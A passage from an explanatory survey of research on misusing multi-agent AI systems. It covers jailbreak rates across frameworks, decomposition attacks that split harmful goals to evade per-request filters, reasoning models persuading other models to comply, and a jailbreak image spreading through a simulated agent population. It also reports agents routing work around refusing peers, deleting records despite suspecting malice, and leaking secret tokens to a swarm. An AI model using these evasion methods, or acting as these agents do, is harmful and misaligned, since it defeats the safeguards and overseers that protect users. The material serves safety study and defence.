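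Several other things changed along with the number of agents. Each framework had its own system prompts, so each needed its own version of the jailbreak. The researchers also gave a single agent five steps to succeed and a group ten steps.

Changing the framework can by itself greatly affect how often attacks succeed. *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (October 2026) compares models on their own with the same models inside a harness, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions. It reports that an automated attack called PAIR succeeded on 2 percent of requests with GPT-5.5 alone, and on 60 percent with GPT-5.5 in either of two chemistry harnesses. With GPT-5.2, one of those harnesses lowered the rate from 56 to 36 percent. A comparison of CAMEL with ChatDev could include similar effects in either direction.

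The results for individual roles are better evidence that an agent's position matters, because the framework and the number of agents stayed the same. But they do not show that one agent made another more willing to do harm. ChatDev's agents work in sequence, so a reviewer with a harmful role sees a request only if the unaltered agents before it have accepted it. An altered product officer acts near the start and can turn the request into a specification, which a programmer might follow without becoming more willing to do harm. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to give the same agent the same request with and without a compliant agent before it.

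Later work on hijacking gives the pattern some support. In *Benchmarking the Robustness of Agentic Systems to Adversarially-Induced Harms* (2025), the most effective hostile agents were also planners and managers, including a chief editor and a CEO. Specialised agents, such as one that reports the weather, were less effective, perhaps because other agents do not expect orders from them. *Don't Trust Your Upstream* (2025) found that agents along a chain rejected openly harmful instructions more often than those that resembled ordinary work. A chain can therefore give some protection, but less when the harm is hard to recognise.

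### One dangerous agent, or all of them

In *PsySafe*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) gave agents "dark traits", the negative sides of six dimensions of human morality taken from psychology, and instructions to act on them. They measured the "process danger rate", the share of tasks on which at least one agent behaves dangerously at some point, and the "joint danger rate", the share on which all the agents do so in the same round of conversation.

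These rates can differ widely. In a group built with AutoGen, a framework from Microsoft, the full attack produced dangerous behaviour from at least one agent on 97.7 percent of harmful tasks. Both agents behaved dangerously on 13.6 percent of tasks in the first round and 7.5 percent in the third. Which rate better reflects the danger depends on whether one agent can complete the harm alone.

The attack also worked on harmless tasks, such as ordinary coding questions. On every one of these tasks, at least one AutoGen agent gave a dangerous answer, and the joint rate was 51 percent in the first round, higher than on harmful tasks. Zhang and colleagues suggest that harmless requests don't trigger the model's safety training as openly harmful ones do. The result also fits the idea that a model given a wicked character will behave wickedly whatever the question.

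Their results for AutoGPT can be used to roughly test whether agents fail independently. The researchers had two of its agents, one that sets goals and one that makes plans, each act once. Under the full attack, at least one agent was dangerous on 95.3 percent of harmful tasks, and both were on 73.6 percent. Given the first figure, if the agents had failed independently, both could have been dangerous on at most about 61 percent, so they tended to fail on the same tasks. One agent may have influenced the other, but both used GPT-3.5 and faced the same attack, which would also make their failures coincide.

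Other results count against a strong domino effect. When the attack reached CAMEL only through the human's input, at least one agent was dangerous on 85.2 percent of harmful tasks, but the joint rate did not exceed 5.5 percent in any round. More generally, joint danger tended to fall as conversations went on. Zhang and colleagues think harmful text builds up in the agents' shared record until it triggers their safety training. Some agents corrected themselves after a dangerous start.

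Adding an agent can also make a group safer. In a smaller test on AutoGen, the researchers added a "police" agent to criticise dangerous output. Joint danger in the third round fell from 21.5 to 4.6 percent of harmful tasks, but at least one agent still misbehaved on 98.4 percent, the same as before. Because the extra agent had a special role, this test does not measure the effect of the number of agents either.

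### Four agents, connected in different ways

Kavathekar, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *TAMAS*, kept the number of agents fixed and changed how they worked together. They built a group of four agents for each of five fields: education, law, finance, healthcare and news. Their benchmark has 300 attacks, or 50 of each of six types:

- **Direct prompt injection** adds a malicious instruction to the user's request.
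- **Impersonation** adds a false claim that someone in authority wants the action.
- **Indirect prompt injection** hides an instruction in material that an agent reads, such as a tool's output.
- **A Byzantine agent** gives false or useless answers to disrupt the work.
- **Colluding agents** work together toward a malicious goal.
- **Contradicting agents** give conflicting answers so that the task fails.

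Most of these are forms of hijacking, but the results also show how often a group declines an openly malicious instruction. The researchers classified each run as an immediate refusal, a refusal partway through, a failed attempt, or a successful attack. This avoids a common problem, since a low success rate alone could reflect either refusal or incompetence.

In AutoGen, the four agents could work under a central planner (Magentic-One), take turns in a fixed order (Round Robin) or hand the task to one another (Swarm). For direct prompt injection, the share of successful attacks changed with the arrangement:

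| Model | Central planner | Fixed turns | Handing over |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 78% | 92% | 88% |
| GPT-4 | 76% | 80% | 56% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 84% | 40% | 18% |

No arrangement of agents was safest for every model. Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite refused 68 percent of these attacks when the agents handed work to one another, but only 4 percent under a central planner.

The framework also mattered. Kavathekar and colleagues combined the outcomes into a safety score out of 100, which rises with refusals and falls with attempted or successful attacks. With the same small Llama model and the same number of agents working in a fixed order, the score was about 14 in the AutoGen framework and 91 in CrewAI. A difference of this size makes it hard to attribute much of the rise in *Evil Geniuses* to the number of agents, because every change of number there also meant a change of framework.

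The success rate of the attack by colluding agents depends on how success is defined. The attack counted as successful only if both agents used their malicious tools, which GPT-4o agents did in 6 percent of runs in AutoGen's fixed-turn arrangement. At least one agent did so in 48 percent. These figures are only a rough guide, because for one Llama model the published rate for both agents is higher than the rate for at least one, which is impossible. Hardly any of the failures were refusals. The agents went along with the plan but failed to carry it out, so more capable models might succeed more often without being any more willing.

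Kavathekar and colleagues also tested an agent that tried to influence the others only through persuasion. This failed with every model and arrangement, so they left it out of the main benchmark. The result is hard to reconcile with a domino effect that works through talk alone, at least for these models and this attempt at persuasion. In another run, an agent noted that a request to delete all quiz records might be malicious, then deleted them anyway.

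### What a single agent will do

To tell whether a group is easier to misuse, researchers need to know how one agent handles the same kind of task. *AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, 2024) provides a detailed baseline for the models of that year. The team, mainly from Gray Swan AI and the UK AI Security Institute, wrote 110 openly malicious tasks in 11 categories, including fraud, harassment and cybercrime. They varied how much detail or guidance each task gives, bringing the total to 440.

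One agent works on each task in a loop, calling a tool, reading the result and deciding what to do next. The tools are simulated and have no effect outside the test. Each harmful task has a harmless counterpart that needs similar steps. For example, a task to order a forged passport is paired with a task to report a lost one. The pairs let the researchers tell whether a jailbreak has damaged an agent's abilities as well as its refusals.

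The main result is a harm score, which gives partial credit for each part of the task the agent completes. Most checks, such as whether the agent called the right tools in the right order, use fixed rules. Another language model judges only narrow matters, such as whether a message is convincing. Partial credit makes the harm score different from an attack success rate, because an agent can score 50 percent without fully completing half of the tasks.

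| Model | Attack | Harm score | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | None | 48.4% | 48.9% |
| GPT-4o | Jailbreak | 72.7% | 13.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | None | 13.5% | 85.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Jailbreak | 68.7% | 16.7% |
| Mistral Large 2 | None | 82.2% | 1.1% |
| Mistral Large 2 | Jailbreak | 80.5% | 0.0% |

The jailbreak was a single template, written for chatbots and slightly adapted for agents. It barely reduced the model's ability. On tasks it did not refuse, the jailbroken Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 81.9 percent, compared with 82.0 percent on the harmless versions. Mistral Large 2 hardly needed a jailbreak, since it refused only 1.1 percent of the time without one. At that rate, a chain of seven agents that any refusal can stop would still go ahead about 93 percent of the time, so a domino effect could add little.

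Giving one agent repeated attempts can produce a gain that looks much like the benefit of using a group. When Andriushchenko and colleagues gave the jailbroken GPT-4o five tries at each task and kept the best, its average harm score rose from 70.7 to 83.7 percent. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rose from 65.1 to 79.7 percent. If a study compares seven agents with one agent that gets a single try, the difference it measures will include the effect of extra attempts.

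Models also seem to refuse less often as single agents than as chatbots. Andriushchenko and colleagues rewrote 76 of the tasks so that a model could answer them in one message without tools. Without a jailbreak, GPT-4o refused 72.7 percent of the chat requests but 50 percent of the agent tasks. With the jailbreak, Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 72.7 percent of the chat requests and 29.5 percent of the agent tasks. But Claude 3 Haiku refused more often as an agent when jailbroken.

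Newer models show a similar weakness. In *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (2026), giving models tools raised the rate at which they failed to refuse harmful requests that included images by an average of 5.7 percentage points. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had the lowest average rate without tools, but its rate still rose from 13.6 to 18.1 percent with them. *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) found that models sometimes refused an unsafe request in writing but made the tool call anyway. A group of agents with tools may therefore be more dangerous than a chatbot because of the tools rather than the number of agents.

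Recent tests of single agents use different tasks and attacks from *AgentHarm*, so their results are not directly comparable with it. In *Delegated Misalignment* (2026), the most cautious of six models, a version of Claude, refused 59.18 percent of 49 hazardous tasks when no jailbreak was used. Every model fully complied with at least 14 percent of the tasks. *AgentLAB* (2026) tested attacks spread over many turns, which succeeded on average more than about 70 percent of the time against agents using OpenAI's GPT-5.1. Single agents are still easy enough to misuse that an attacker will often not need a group.

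Groups may also behave differently from single agents because agents that read each other's messages usually have more text to process. Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025), in *When Refusals Fail*, tested single agents with up to 200,000 tokens of context (a token is a word or part of a word). As the context grew, GPT-4.1 nano's refusal rate rose from about 5 to 40 percent, while Grok 4 Fast's fell from about 80 to 10 percent. Longer exchanges could therefore make a group look safer with one model and more dangerous with another.

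### The same model alone and in an organisation

The closest comparison is *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), in which researchers at Anthropic gave the same business problems to a single agent and to a group built from the same model. Ten problems were for a consultancy and two for a software team. The consulting problems came from real cases in which US regulators had accused companies of unlawful conduct. One asked for ways to make a regional bank more profitable, a goal that a real lender had pursued through discriminatory loans.

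The experiment tests whether a group is more willing than one agent to pursue a goal by harmful means. It does not directly test misuse, because nobody asked the agents to break the law. The researchers scored each proposal for business value and for how well it followed Anthropic's published rules for Claude. To reduce the effect of role-play, they gave the single consultant a list of the group's roles and asked it to imagine the members' discussion before writing its report.

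The groups' proposals had more business value than the single agent's but followed the rules less well. With Claude Opus 4.1, the single agent scored 2.92 points higher on ethics, on a scale from 1 to 7. Human judges who did not know which system had written each proposal also found a gap.

Part of the reason was that agents worked around refusals. When some agents in the consultancy refused to take part, the others stopped emailing them and passed their work to agents who would do it, and the final report usually went ahead. This is close to the rule under which one compliant agent is enough, though no outsider had to arrange it. Removing every refusal from the comparison still left a gap of 2.27 points, so refusals accounted for only about 22 percent of the difference. Shen, Zhu and colleagues attribute much of the rest to the division of work, which led agents to concentrate on their own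 small problems and lose sight of ethical limits that applied to the whole task.

This comparison holds the model fixed. *Evil Geniuses* also did so across its frameworks, but it did not control for the roles. This comparison still changes more than the number of agents, because agents in an organisation also divide the work and exchange messages. The researchers say they do not expect every model to show the gap.

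None of these main comparisons isolates the effect of the number of agents. A study that isolated it would use the same model, framework and tools throughout, and would give a single agent as many attempts and as much computing time as the whole group. It would then add agents while keeping the rule for handling refusals fixed, and repeat the test under a different rule. For now, the better-supported explanation for a group's extra risk is how it handles refusals and divides the work, and a large group that stops at the first refusal may well be harder to misuse than one agent.

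## How does splitting a harmful goal into parts avoid refusal?

A group of agents can work around a refusal by passing the task to another member. An attacker can also try to prevent the refusal through decomposition, which means splitting the harmful goal into requests that a model has little reason to decline. The attackers in the 2025 espionage campaign also used this technique.

Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks*, illustrate the idea with a robotics project. A user might ask about battery chemistry, motor torque and sensor calibration in three separate conversations. The questions have little in common, but the answers all help with the same robot. Now suppose that a developer has forbidden its model to help anyone build a robot. A filter scores each request from 0 to 1 and blocks everything above 0.5:

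| Request | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Build a robot | 0.9 | Blocked |
| Explain battery chemistry | 0.1 | Answered |
| Explain motor torque | 0.2 | Answered |
| Explain sensor calibration | 0.2 | Answered |

The filter scores each part correctly, since most people who ask about motor torque are not building robots. The user's plan connects the questions, but the filter never receives that plan. Lowering the threshold to 0.15 would block two of the parts, but it would also block questions from people repairing an electric wheelchair or a weather station. Adding up each user's scores would not work well either, because a curious person who asked ten unrelated questions scoring 0.1 each would have a higher total than the robot builder.

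### What the answers give away together

Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, measure the harm by what the attacker learns. Let p be the probability that the attacker assigns to the correct answer to a forbidden question before the attack, and q the probability afterwards. Then:

leakage = q × log( q / p )

An attacker who is guessing among four options starts with p = 0.25. If answers to harmless questions raise p to 0.9, the leakage is about 1.15 (using natural logarithms), even if no answer contains anything forbidden.

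Limiting how much each answer leaks only loosely limits the total. Glukhov and colleagues prove that if each answer leaks at most ε on average, the bound for k answers is kε, plus an extra amount if the answers depend on one another. A limit of 0.1 per answer therefore guarantees only that twelve answers leak no more than 1.2, and a leak of 1.2 is enough for the attacker in the example.

In one experiment on this method, called decomposition, a small model split forbidden questions into parts, sent them to a larger model behind a filter, and worked out an answer from the replies. With a small Mistral model as the attacker, leakage on biology questions averaged 0.95, compared with 0.43 for the jailbreak PAIR. Out of about six requests per attack, the filter flagged an average of 0.34 for decomposition and 1.15 for PAIR.

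Splitting a goal this way is not strictly a jailbreak, because the larger model does not have to do anything it was trained to refuse. An evaluator who graded its answers one at a time could record an attack success rate of zero even though the attacker got everything they wanted.

### A model that refuses and a model that complies

Some harmful goals include a part that is openly harmful however the attacker words it. In *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) studied attackers who give that part to a different model. They noticed that many harmful tasks combine hard but harmless work with easy but harmful work. A capable model that refuses harmful requests can do the hard, harmless work, and a weaker model that complies can do the easy, harmful work.

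The researchers' main test had 300 tasks, made from 100 programming questions with three possible security flaws each, and every task asked for a program with a deliberate flaw. The capable model wrote an ordinary program without being told about the flaw, and a weak model then added it. GPT-4 judged whether the program worked and contained the flaw. To check whether splitting alone was enough, the researchers also had each weak model do both steps itself.

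| Weak model | Alone, one request | Alone, both steps | With Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 4.0% |
| Llama 2 70B | 2.0% | 3.3% | 42.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 24.3% | 17.0% | 49.7% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 25.3% | 16.3% | 31.3% |

On its own, Claude 3 Opus succeeded on none of the tasks, whether it received one request or two. The two Mistral models did worse when they split the work without a second model, so the gains came mostly from the capable model's programming. Llama 2 70B gained the most, and Mixtral gained much less.

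When a task had no obvious harmless part, the weak model made up three related but harmless tasks, the capable model solved them, and the weak model used the solutions as worked examples. On 130 hacking tasks, this raised Mixtral's success rate from 10.8 to 21.5 percent when Claude 3 Opus was the capable model.

Both experiments used tasks written by Claude and relied on GPT-4's judgement. Jones and colleagues judged a third experiment by hand, without knowing which system had made each result. Two image models together produced the intended explicit images of people in unrealistic settings 30 percent of the time, while neither model alone did so more than 2 percent of the time. The researchers made little effort to jailbreak the capable models, so a good jailbreak might have done better on some tasks.

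They conclude that even a perfectly aligned model can contribute to harm without writing anything harmful. A developer who tests a model only by itself will miss this. The risk can also change after release whenever another company publishes a new model.

### Does it still work on newer models?

Adding a capable model doesn't help an attacker if the weak model can already do the task. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (*Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, 2025) therefore looked for questions that weak models get wrong and safety-trained models refuse. About 1 percent of their 4,800 candidates passed every filter, including 50 multiple-choice questions on biology. Each attack could call the capable model up to twelve times per question.

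OpenAI's GPT-5 answered 1.3 percent of the questions correctly when asked directly. The best jailbreak raised this to 18.7 percent. Using a weak model to split the questions into parts raised it to 45.3 percent, or 50.6 percent after the researchers trained the weak model to split them better. GPT-5 answered about half of the parts. The weak model chooses the final answer and would sometimes be right by chance, so only the part of a score above that level counts as uplift.

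Decomposition was less useful against models that refused less. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 64.7 percent of the questions when asked directly. The improved decomposition raised this to 82 percent, but the best jailbreaks reached 88.7 percent. On a separate set of questions that models answer willingly, splitting lowered accuracy, so the gains on refused questions probably did not come simply from making more calls.

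Liao and colleagues tested eight models on 600 harmful goals, each split into five neutral questions. The models answered about 90 percent of these questions with no sign of refusal. GPT-5.2, which was more careful than most, partly refused 19 percent but fully refused only 1.8 percent. A partial refusal can still give the attacker usable pieces. Larger models in the Qwen and Gemma families tended to give more useful pieces than smaller ones, according to a panel of model judges.

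*A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (2026) also reports that Claude Sonnet 4's help averaged a usability score of 1.25 for openly malicious requests and 2.03 for harmless-looking parts of a harmful goal. The study's system-level jailbreaks had no clear effect, though more sophisticated ones might.

### STING: a simulated user made of four agents

These attackers mostly collected text and assembled it themselves, but an agent with tools can also carry out the parts. In *Helpful to a Fault*, Talokar, Tarun and colleagues (2026) built a test called STING, in which four agents together play a malicious user and talk to the agent under test.

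A strategist receives the harmful goal, invents an innocent-seeming identity for the user and divides the goal into phases. An attacker then writes messages in that identity, working on one phase at a time. After each reply, a refusal detector checks whether the target declined. If the target did not decline, a phase-completion checker decides whether the phase is finished. The attacker uses the explanations from these checks to try again or move on to the next phase. A strategy succeeds if the target completes every phase within ten turns, and the simulated user can try up to ten strategies.

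The study used 44 harmful tasks from *AgentHarm*, each in four versions, for 176 scenarios. It used that benchmark's harm score, which gives partial credit, and kept the best score from all the strategies tried.

| Target model | Single request | STING, up to 5 strategies | STING, up to 10 strategies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next | 35.1% | 67.8% | 72.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 31.2% | 57.2% | 61.8% |
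| Gemini 3 Flash | 45.9% | 47.6% | 50.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 24.3% | 29.7% | 34.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16.0% | 28.0% | 32.3% |

The scores for three of the five models roughly doubled. Gemini's gain is within the margin of error, which is about 4 to 6 points either way for most of these figures.

STING's extra attempts favour it in this comparison, but probably don't fully explain the result. X-Teaming, an earlier multi-turn attack designed for chatbots, also had five strategies but did worse than a single request on every model.

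STING also combines decomposition with a false identity and persistence after a refusal, and the main results do not separate their effects. A further test suggests the plan matters a good deal. Replacing the strategist with a weaker model lowered the average score against Qwen3-Next from about 70 to 59 percent, while weakening the attacker and the two judges made little difference. The weaker strategist's phases overlapped more in the tools they used, and it may also have invented less convincing identities.

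### How soon an attack succeeds

Two models can have the same final success rate although one gives in much sooner. To capture this, Talokar and colleagues count the strategies needed for the first success. Let D(s) be the share of scenarios in which one of the first s strategies succeeds. Their measure, restricted mean jailbreak discovery (RMJD), is

RMJD = D(1) + D(2) + … + D(10)

Suppose two models each comply in 60 percent of scenarios. A model that always does so on the first strategy has an RMJD of 10 × 0.6 = 6, while one that does so only on the tenth has an RMJD of 0.6. Among the five models tested, Qwen3-Next complied soonest and Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted best. This ranking roughly matched the ranking by harm score.

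The researchers used the same approach to compare languages. Earlier studies of chatbots had found that harmful requests succeed more often in low-resource languages, which have little text available for training. Talokar and colleagues ran STING on three of the models in English, Chinese, French, Ukrainian, Hindi, Urdu and Telugu. They estimated how likely the next strategy was to succeed after all the earlier ones had failed, and compared each language with English.

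Low-resource languages did not consistently help the attacker. Gemini 3 Flash was easier to misuse in Urdu, but also in French, which has plenty of training text. GPT-5.1 showed no clear differences between languages. Qwen3-Next was harder to misuse in Hindi and Telugu, apparently because it used its tools less well in some languages and so failed to finish the phases. On harmless tasks, all three models did about equally well in every language.

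An attacker can still succeed more often by switching languages. Against GPT-5.1, STING succeeded on 44 percent of scenarios in English and 53 percent in Hindi, the language in which it succeeded most often. It succeeded in at least one of the seven languages on 77 percent of scenarios, though with seven times as many attempts.

### The price of refusing the parts

Developers could train models to refuse more of the parts, but honest users ask for most of the same things. If one in 10,000 people who ask a certain question is planning harm, refusing to answer it turns away 9,999 honest users for every person planning harm.

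A filter that sees only one request at a time has trouble telling part of a harmful goal from a harmless request. Brown and colleagues tested the safety filter Llama Guard 3 on parts of questions that models refuse and parts of questions that they answer freely. It ranked the part from a refused question as more dangerous about 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. In a preliminary test by Talokar and colleagues, Llama Guard rejected 47.2 percent of *AgentHarm*'s harmless tasks. Those tasks were designed to resemble harmful ones, so the rate in ordinary use would probably be lower.

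Glukhov and colleagues prove that any defence that guarantees a limit on leakage also limits how useful the model can be. In one simple defence, the model gives its real answer with probability t and otherwise returns nothing:

t = (leakage allowed per answer) / (most that any one answer could leak)

If an answer could leak up to 0.5 and the developer allows 0.1, the model can answer only 20 percent of the time, so honest users get a fifth of the benefit. To keep the total leak from twelve independent answers below 0.1, the model could give each answer less than 2 percent of the time. These limits guarantee protection against the most skilled attacker, but a developer may accept weaker protection so that honest users keep more of the benefit.

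For example, Talokar and colleagues added a system prompt telling the agent to refuse when the conversation as a whole clearly revealed a harmful plan. In English, this lowered Qwen3-Next's harm score under STING by 39 percent and its score on harmless tasks by about 6 percent. For GPT-5.1, the reductions were 14 and 3 percent.

A model that recognises a harmful plan late may still be able to stop it. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) uses 582 harmful goals, each split into three to thirteen parts. Of these, 479 become achievable only at the last part, so refusing that one request could be enough. To recognise the plan, the model has to see the earlier parts, and an attacker can hide them by starting a new conversation for each. Developers can try to link conversations from the same user, but an attacker can also take the last part to another company's model.

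## How does one agent draw others into harmful behaviour?

In the attacks described so far, an outside attacker did most of the planning, by choosing the roles, dividing the work or deciding which model would get which part. But agents also read what other agents write, which can change what they do. An attacker can set one model to persuade another, or plant something in a single agent that spreads as the agents talk. An agent may also break a rule after seeing others break it, sometimes with no attacker involved.

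### Persuasion

In *Large reasoning models are autonomous jailbreak agents*, Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2026) had four models try to jailbreak nine others through conversation. The attackers (DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Grok 3 Mini and Qwen3 235B) were reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. The target does not receive this reasoning, so an attacker can plan in private.

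The researchers put one of 70 harmful requests in the attacker's system prompt, with advice on persuasion and on what to do after a refusal. The attacker opened with a greeting and then had ten turns, with no human help. The target received the whole conversation, so the attacker could start with harmless messages and build up slowly. In PAIR, the older automated attack, the target receives each new prompt without the earlier ones.

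GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 3 scored every reply from 0 to 5, although the last two were also targets. A score of 5 required guidance detailed enough for a layperson to follow. This is close to the strictest of the usual tests of success, except that the researchers could check the accuracy of only some answers.

The paper reports an overall success rate of 97.14 percent, meaning that for 68 of the 70 requests, at least one reply from any target to any attacker got the top score. Each request had 36 conversations (four attackers times nine targets) of ten turns each, so one top-scoring reply out of 360 was enough. The rate is therefore not the chance that a single attempt succeeds.

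Even a fairly weak attack can get a high figure under this rule. Suppose each conversation had a 10 percent chance of success, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of the 36 succeeds would be

1 − 0.9^36 ≈ 0.98

The figures for single models apply the same rule to fewer conversations, and they vary a great deal:

| Conversations counted | Requests with a top score (of 70) | Share |
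|---|---|---|
| All attackers, all targets | 68 | 97.14% |
| DeepSeek-R1 as attacker, all targets | 63 | 90% |
| Qwen3 235B as attacker, all targets | 9 | 12.86% |
| All attackers, DeepSeek-V3 as target | 63 | 90% |
| All attackers, GPT-4o as target | 43 | 61.43% |
| All attackers, Claude 4 Sonnet as target | 2 | 2.86% |

Rates per reply are much lower. The attacks worked best for cybercrime, where 7.89 percent of replies got the top score. The lowest rate was 2.31 percent, for drugs. But these rates make the attack look weaker than it is, because the opening turns of a conversation are meant to be harmless and an attacker may need only one good answer.

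To test whether the conversations made the difference, the researchers also sent the 70 requests directly to the target models. DeepSeek-V3 did worst, giving answers with the highest harm score to 3 requests, compared with 63 under attack. Part of that gap comes from extra attempts, since the attackers had a combined 40 turns with it on each request.

A second control experiment shows that extra turns alone are not enough. DeepSeek-V3, which is not a reasoning model, acted as the attacker with the same instructions and a random subset of the requests. Only 4 of the targets' 900 replies got the top score.

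Hagendorff and colleagues conclude that the attackers' reasoning ability is essential. One weak attacker without this ability is little evidence for that, and Qwen3 235B failed despite being a reasoning model. Qwen3 235B often revealed its plan to the target, or confused its role and began to defend against a jailbreak. DeepSeek-R1 persuaded its targets but often withdrew after a success, citing ethical limits, while Grok 3 Mini continued to request more.

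The attackers also depended on instructions that the researchers had refined through extensive testing. When given only a brief order to jailbreak the target, the attackers did not appear to succeed. With the full instructions, they mostly used the tactics suggested there. The attack therefore takes little skill to run once someone skilled has written the instructions.

The paper warns of an "alignment regression", in which more capable models become better at undoing the safety training of others. This is plausible for the attackers, but not all the targets fit the pattern. Claude 4 Sonnet withstood all four attackers on 68 of the 70 requests and refused in about half of its replies.

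As a simple precaution, the researchers also ended every message from DeepSeek-R1 with a fixed instruction to refuse. This lowered DeepSeek-R1's mean maximum harm score from 4.0 to 2.6, but they tried it on only ten requests and did not measure how much it would reduce the models' usefulness.

### Contagion

A persuader has to win over each target separately, but a jailbreak might spread through a group without further work by the attacker. Gu, Zheng and colleagues (2024) studied this possibility in *Agent Smith* by simulating agents that read images as well as text. Each agent had its own role, a memory of its last few chats and an album of images.

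In every round, the program randomly divided the agents into askers and answerers and paired them. The asker chose an image from its album and asked its partner about it. The partner answered and added the image to its own album. To attack the system, the researchers put one specially altered image into an agent's album. Agents with this image usually chose it over the others, and it led both partners to write a harmful sentence that the researchers had picked in advance.

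The researchers describe the spread with a model of the kind used for infectious diseases. It has these quantities:

- c(t) is the share of agents that carry the image at the start of round t.
- α is the chance that a carrier behaves harmfully in a given round.
- β is the chance that an asker who carries the image passes it to a partner who does not.
- γ is the chance that a carrier recovers in a given round, which happens when newer images push the altered one out of its album.

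The share of agents that carry the image and also behave harmfully is p(t) = α × c(t). For a large group, the share of carriers changes from one round to the next as follows:

c(t+1) = (1 − γ) × c(t) + ½ × β × c(t) × (1 − c(t))

The first term is the carriers that have not recovered, and the second is the new carriers. The second term contains c(t) × (1 − c(t)) because a new infection needs an asker with the image and an answerer without it. It is halved because there are half as many pairs as agents.

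Suppose a group has a million agents, of which 1,000 carry the image, with β = 0.8 and γ = 0.1. About 500 of the carriers will be askers in the first round, and nearly all of their partners will be free of the image. They infect about 400 of them. Meanwhile about 100 carriers recover, so the total goes from 1,000 to about 1,300. If this continues, more than half of the group carries the image after 27 rounds. Growth then slows, because more and more partners already have it, and the share settles at

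1 − 2γ/β = 1 − 0.2/0.8 = 75 percent

The infection dies out if

β ≤ 2γ

With β still at 0.8, carriers must therefore have at least a 40 percent chance of recovering in each round. If the chance is 50 percent, the 1,000 carriers infect about 400 others while 500 recover, which leaves about 900, and the number keeps falling. The condition doesn't depend on how many agents carry the image at the start.

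The spread of an image doesn't depend on α either, so an image can spread widely among agents that seem to behave normally. Something like this happened in Gu and colleagues' failed attacks, where they had altered the image less. The image still passed readily from agent to agent, but carriers often did not produce the chosen sentence. Some wrote something close to it, which the researchers' strict test did not count.

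A larger group gives little protection. If every contact with an infected agent passes on the jailbreak and no agent recovers, going from a million agents to a billion adds only about 14 rounds, by the paper's calculation. An attacker who jailbroke agents one at a time would need a thousand times as many jailbreaks for the larger group.

In simulations of 256 agents that began with one carrier, nearly all the agents had produced the harmful sentence by round 24. The largest simulation had a million agents, and almost all were jailbroken before round 32. The paper's title accurately says that a single image can jailbreak a million agents, but the researchers began this run with that image in 1,024 albums to reduce computation.

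Faster recovery slowed the spread but did not stop it. In one version of the attack, the researchers cut the albums from ten images to two so that the altered image dropped out sooner. It then took about 23 rounds, instead of 18, for 90 percent of the agents to be behaving harmfully at once. The paper leaves open how to build a practical defence that meets the condition.

The simulation was very different from any system in use. Its agents ran on small open-weight models, mostly a 7-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-1.5. They did no work and talked to random partners, whereas agents in a company usually deal with a few fixed colleagues, which limits how far an attack can spread. Every chat also passed on an image, and the researchers had tailored the attack image to the models in the group, using records of earlier chats between similar agents. When they tried written instructions, or instructions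 placed visibly in an image, no agent succumbed. The harmful behaviour consisted of repeating a set phrase, although some of the phrases were in the format that agents use to call tools.

The paper therefore shows that this kind of spread is possible when a jailbreak works on nearly every agent it reaches. It does not estimate how often real agents would pass one on, which would require measuring β and γ in working systems.

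### Two weeks with live agents

Large populations of agents already exist. *Agents of Chaos*, by Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, reports that Moltbook, a discussion site restricted to AI agents, registered 2.6 million of them in its first weeks. In February 2026, the same researchers ran and closely observed a group of just six agents. These used OpenClaw, an open-source program that connects a model to tools, memory and messaging services. Four ran on Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. Each had an owner, an email account and its own virtual computer, and could talk to people and other agents in shared chat channels.

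For two weeks, twenty AI researchers tried to make the agents fail. The eleven case studies include unsafe practices that spread from one agent to another and libellous claims that agents shared among themselves. Most of the other failures began with a person. In one, a researcher who did not own the agent asked it to keep a secret and then to delete the email that contained it. The agent had no tool for deleting email, so it proposed resetting its whole mail program. The researcher approved this twice, and the reset cut the agent off from its own mail.

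The study's design could not show how common such failures are, because Shapira and colleagues were looking for single counterexamples, which are enough to prove that a weakness exists. They also gave the agents more freedom than OpenClaw recommends, since its security advice is not to let untrusted people talk to an agent.

These agents could edit their own memory files and standing instructions, which the program fed back to the model on every turn. A bad practice that an agent wrote down could therefore last much longer than an image in a ten-place album, which amounts to a lower γ. But the agents rarely acted unprompted. They kept asking their owners for instructions, even when told to work independently, so humans started most of what they did. This would tend to slow the spread of harmful behaviour between agents.

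### Peer pressure

In the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a message board that OpenAI's agents had set up made some of the agents more willing to take risks, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI reveals more on Hugging Face AI hack incident*. Two companies then tested how much other agents can influence an agent that is stuck on a task.

TechRadar's *I would imagine this being a problem not only for secret keys* describes a test that AE Studio, a software company that also does alignment research, ran at an internal hackathon. Agents built on nine models had to repair a faulty pricing service while guarding a secret token, a string that works like a password. A swarm of 24 other agents had the solution on a forum. To get it, the agent first had to post the token and run a setup script from the forum.

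In 181 trials with the swarm, agents posted the token 15 percent of the time, compared with 2 percent on an ordinary forum. They ran the script 24 percent of the time with the swarm and 0 percent on the forum.

Those differences are large, but the presence of other agents may not fully explain them. The swarm offered the agent exactly what it needed in exchange for the token. If the ordinary forum contained no request for the token, part of the difference is the effect of being asked. A single agent making the same offer might have been nearly as effective as 24.

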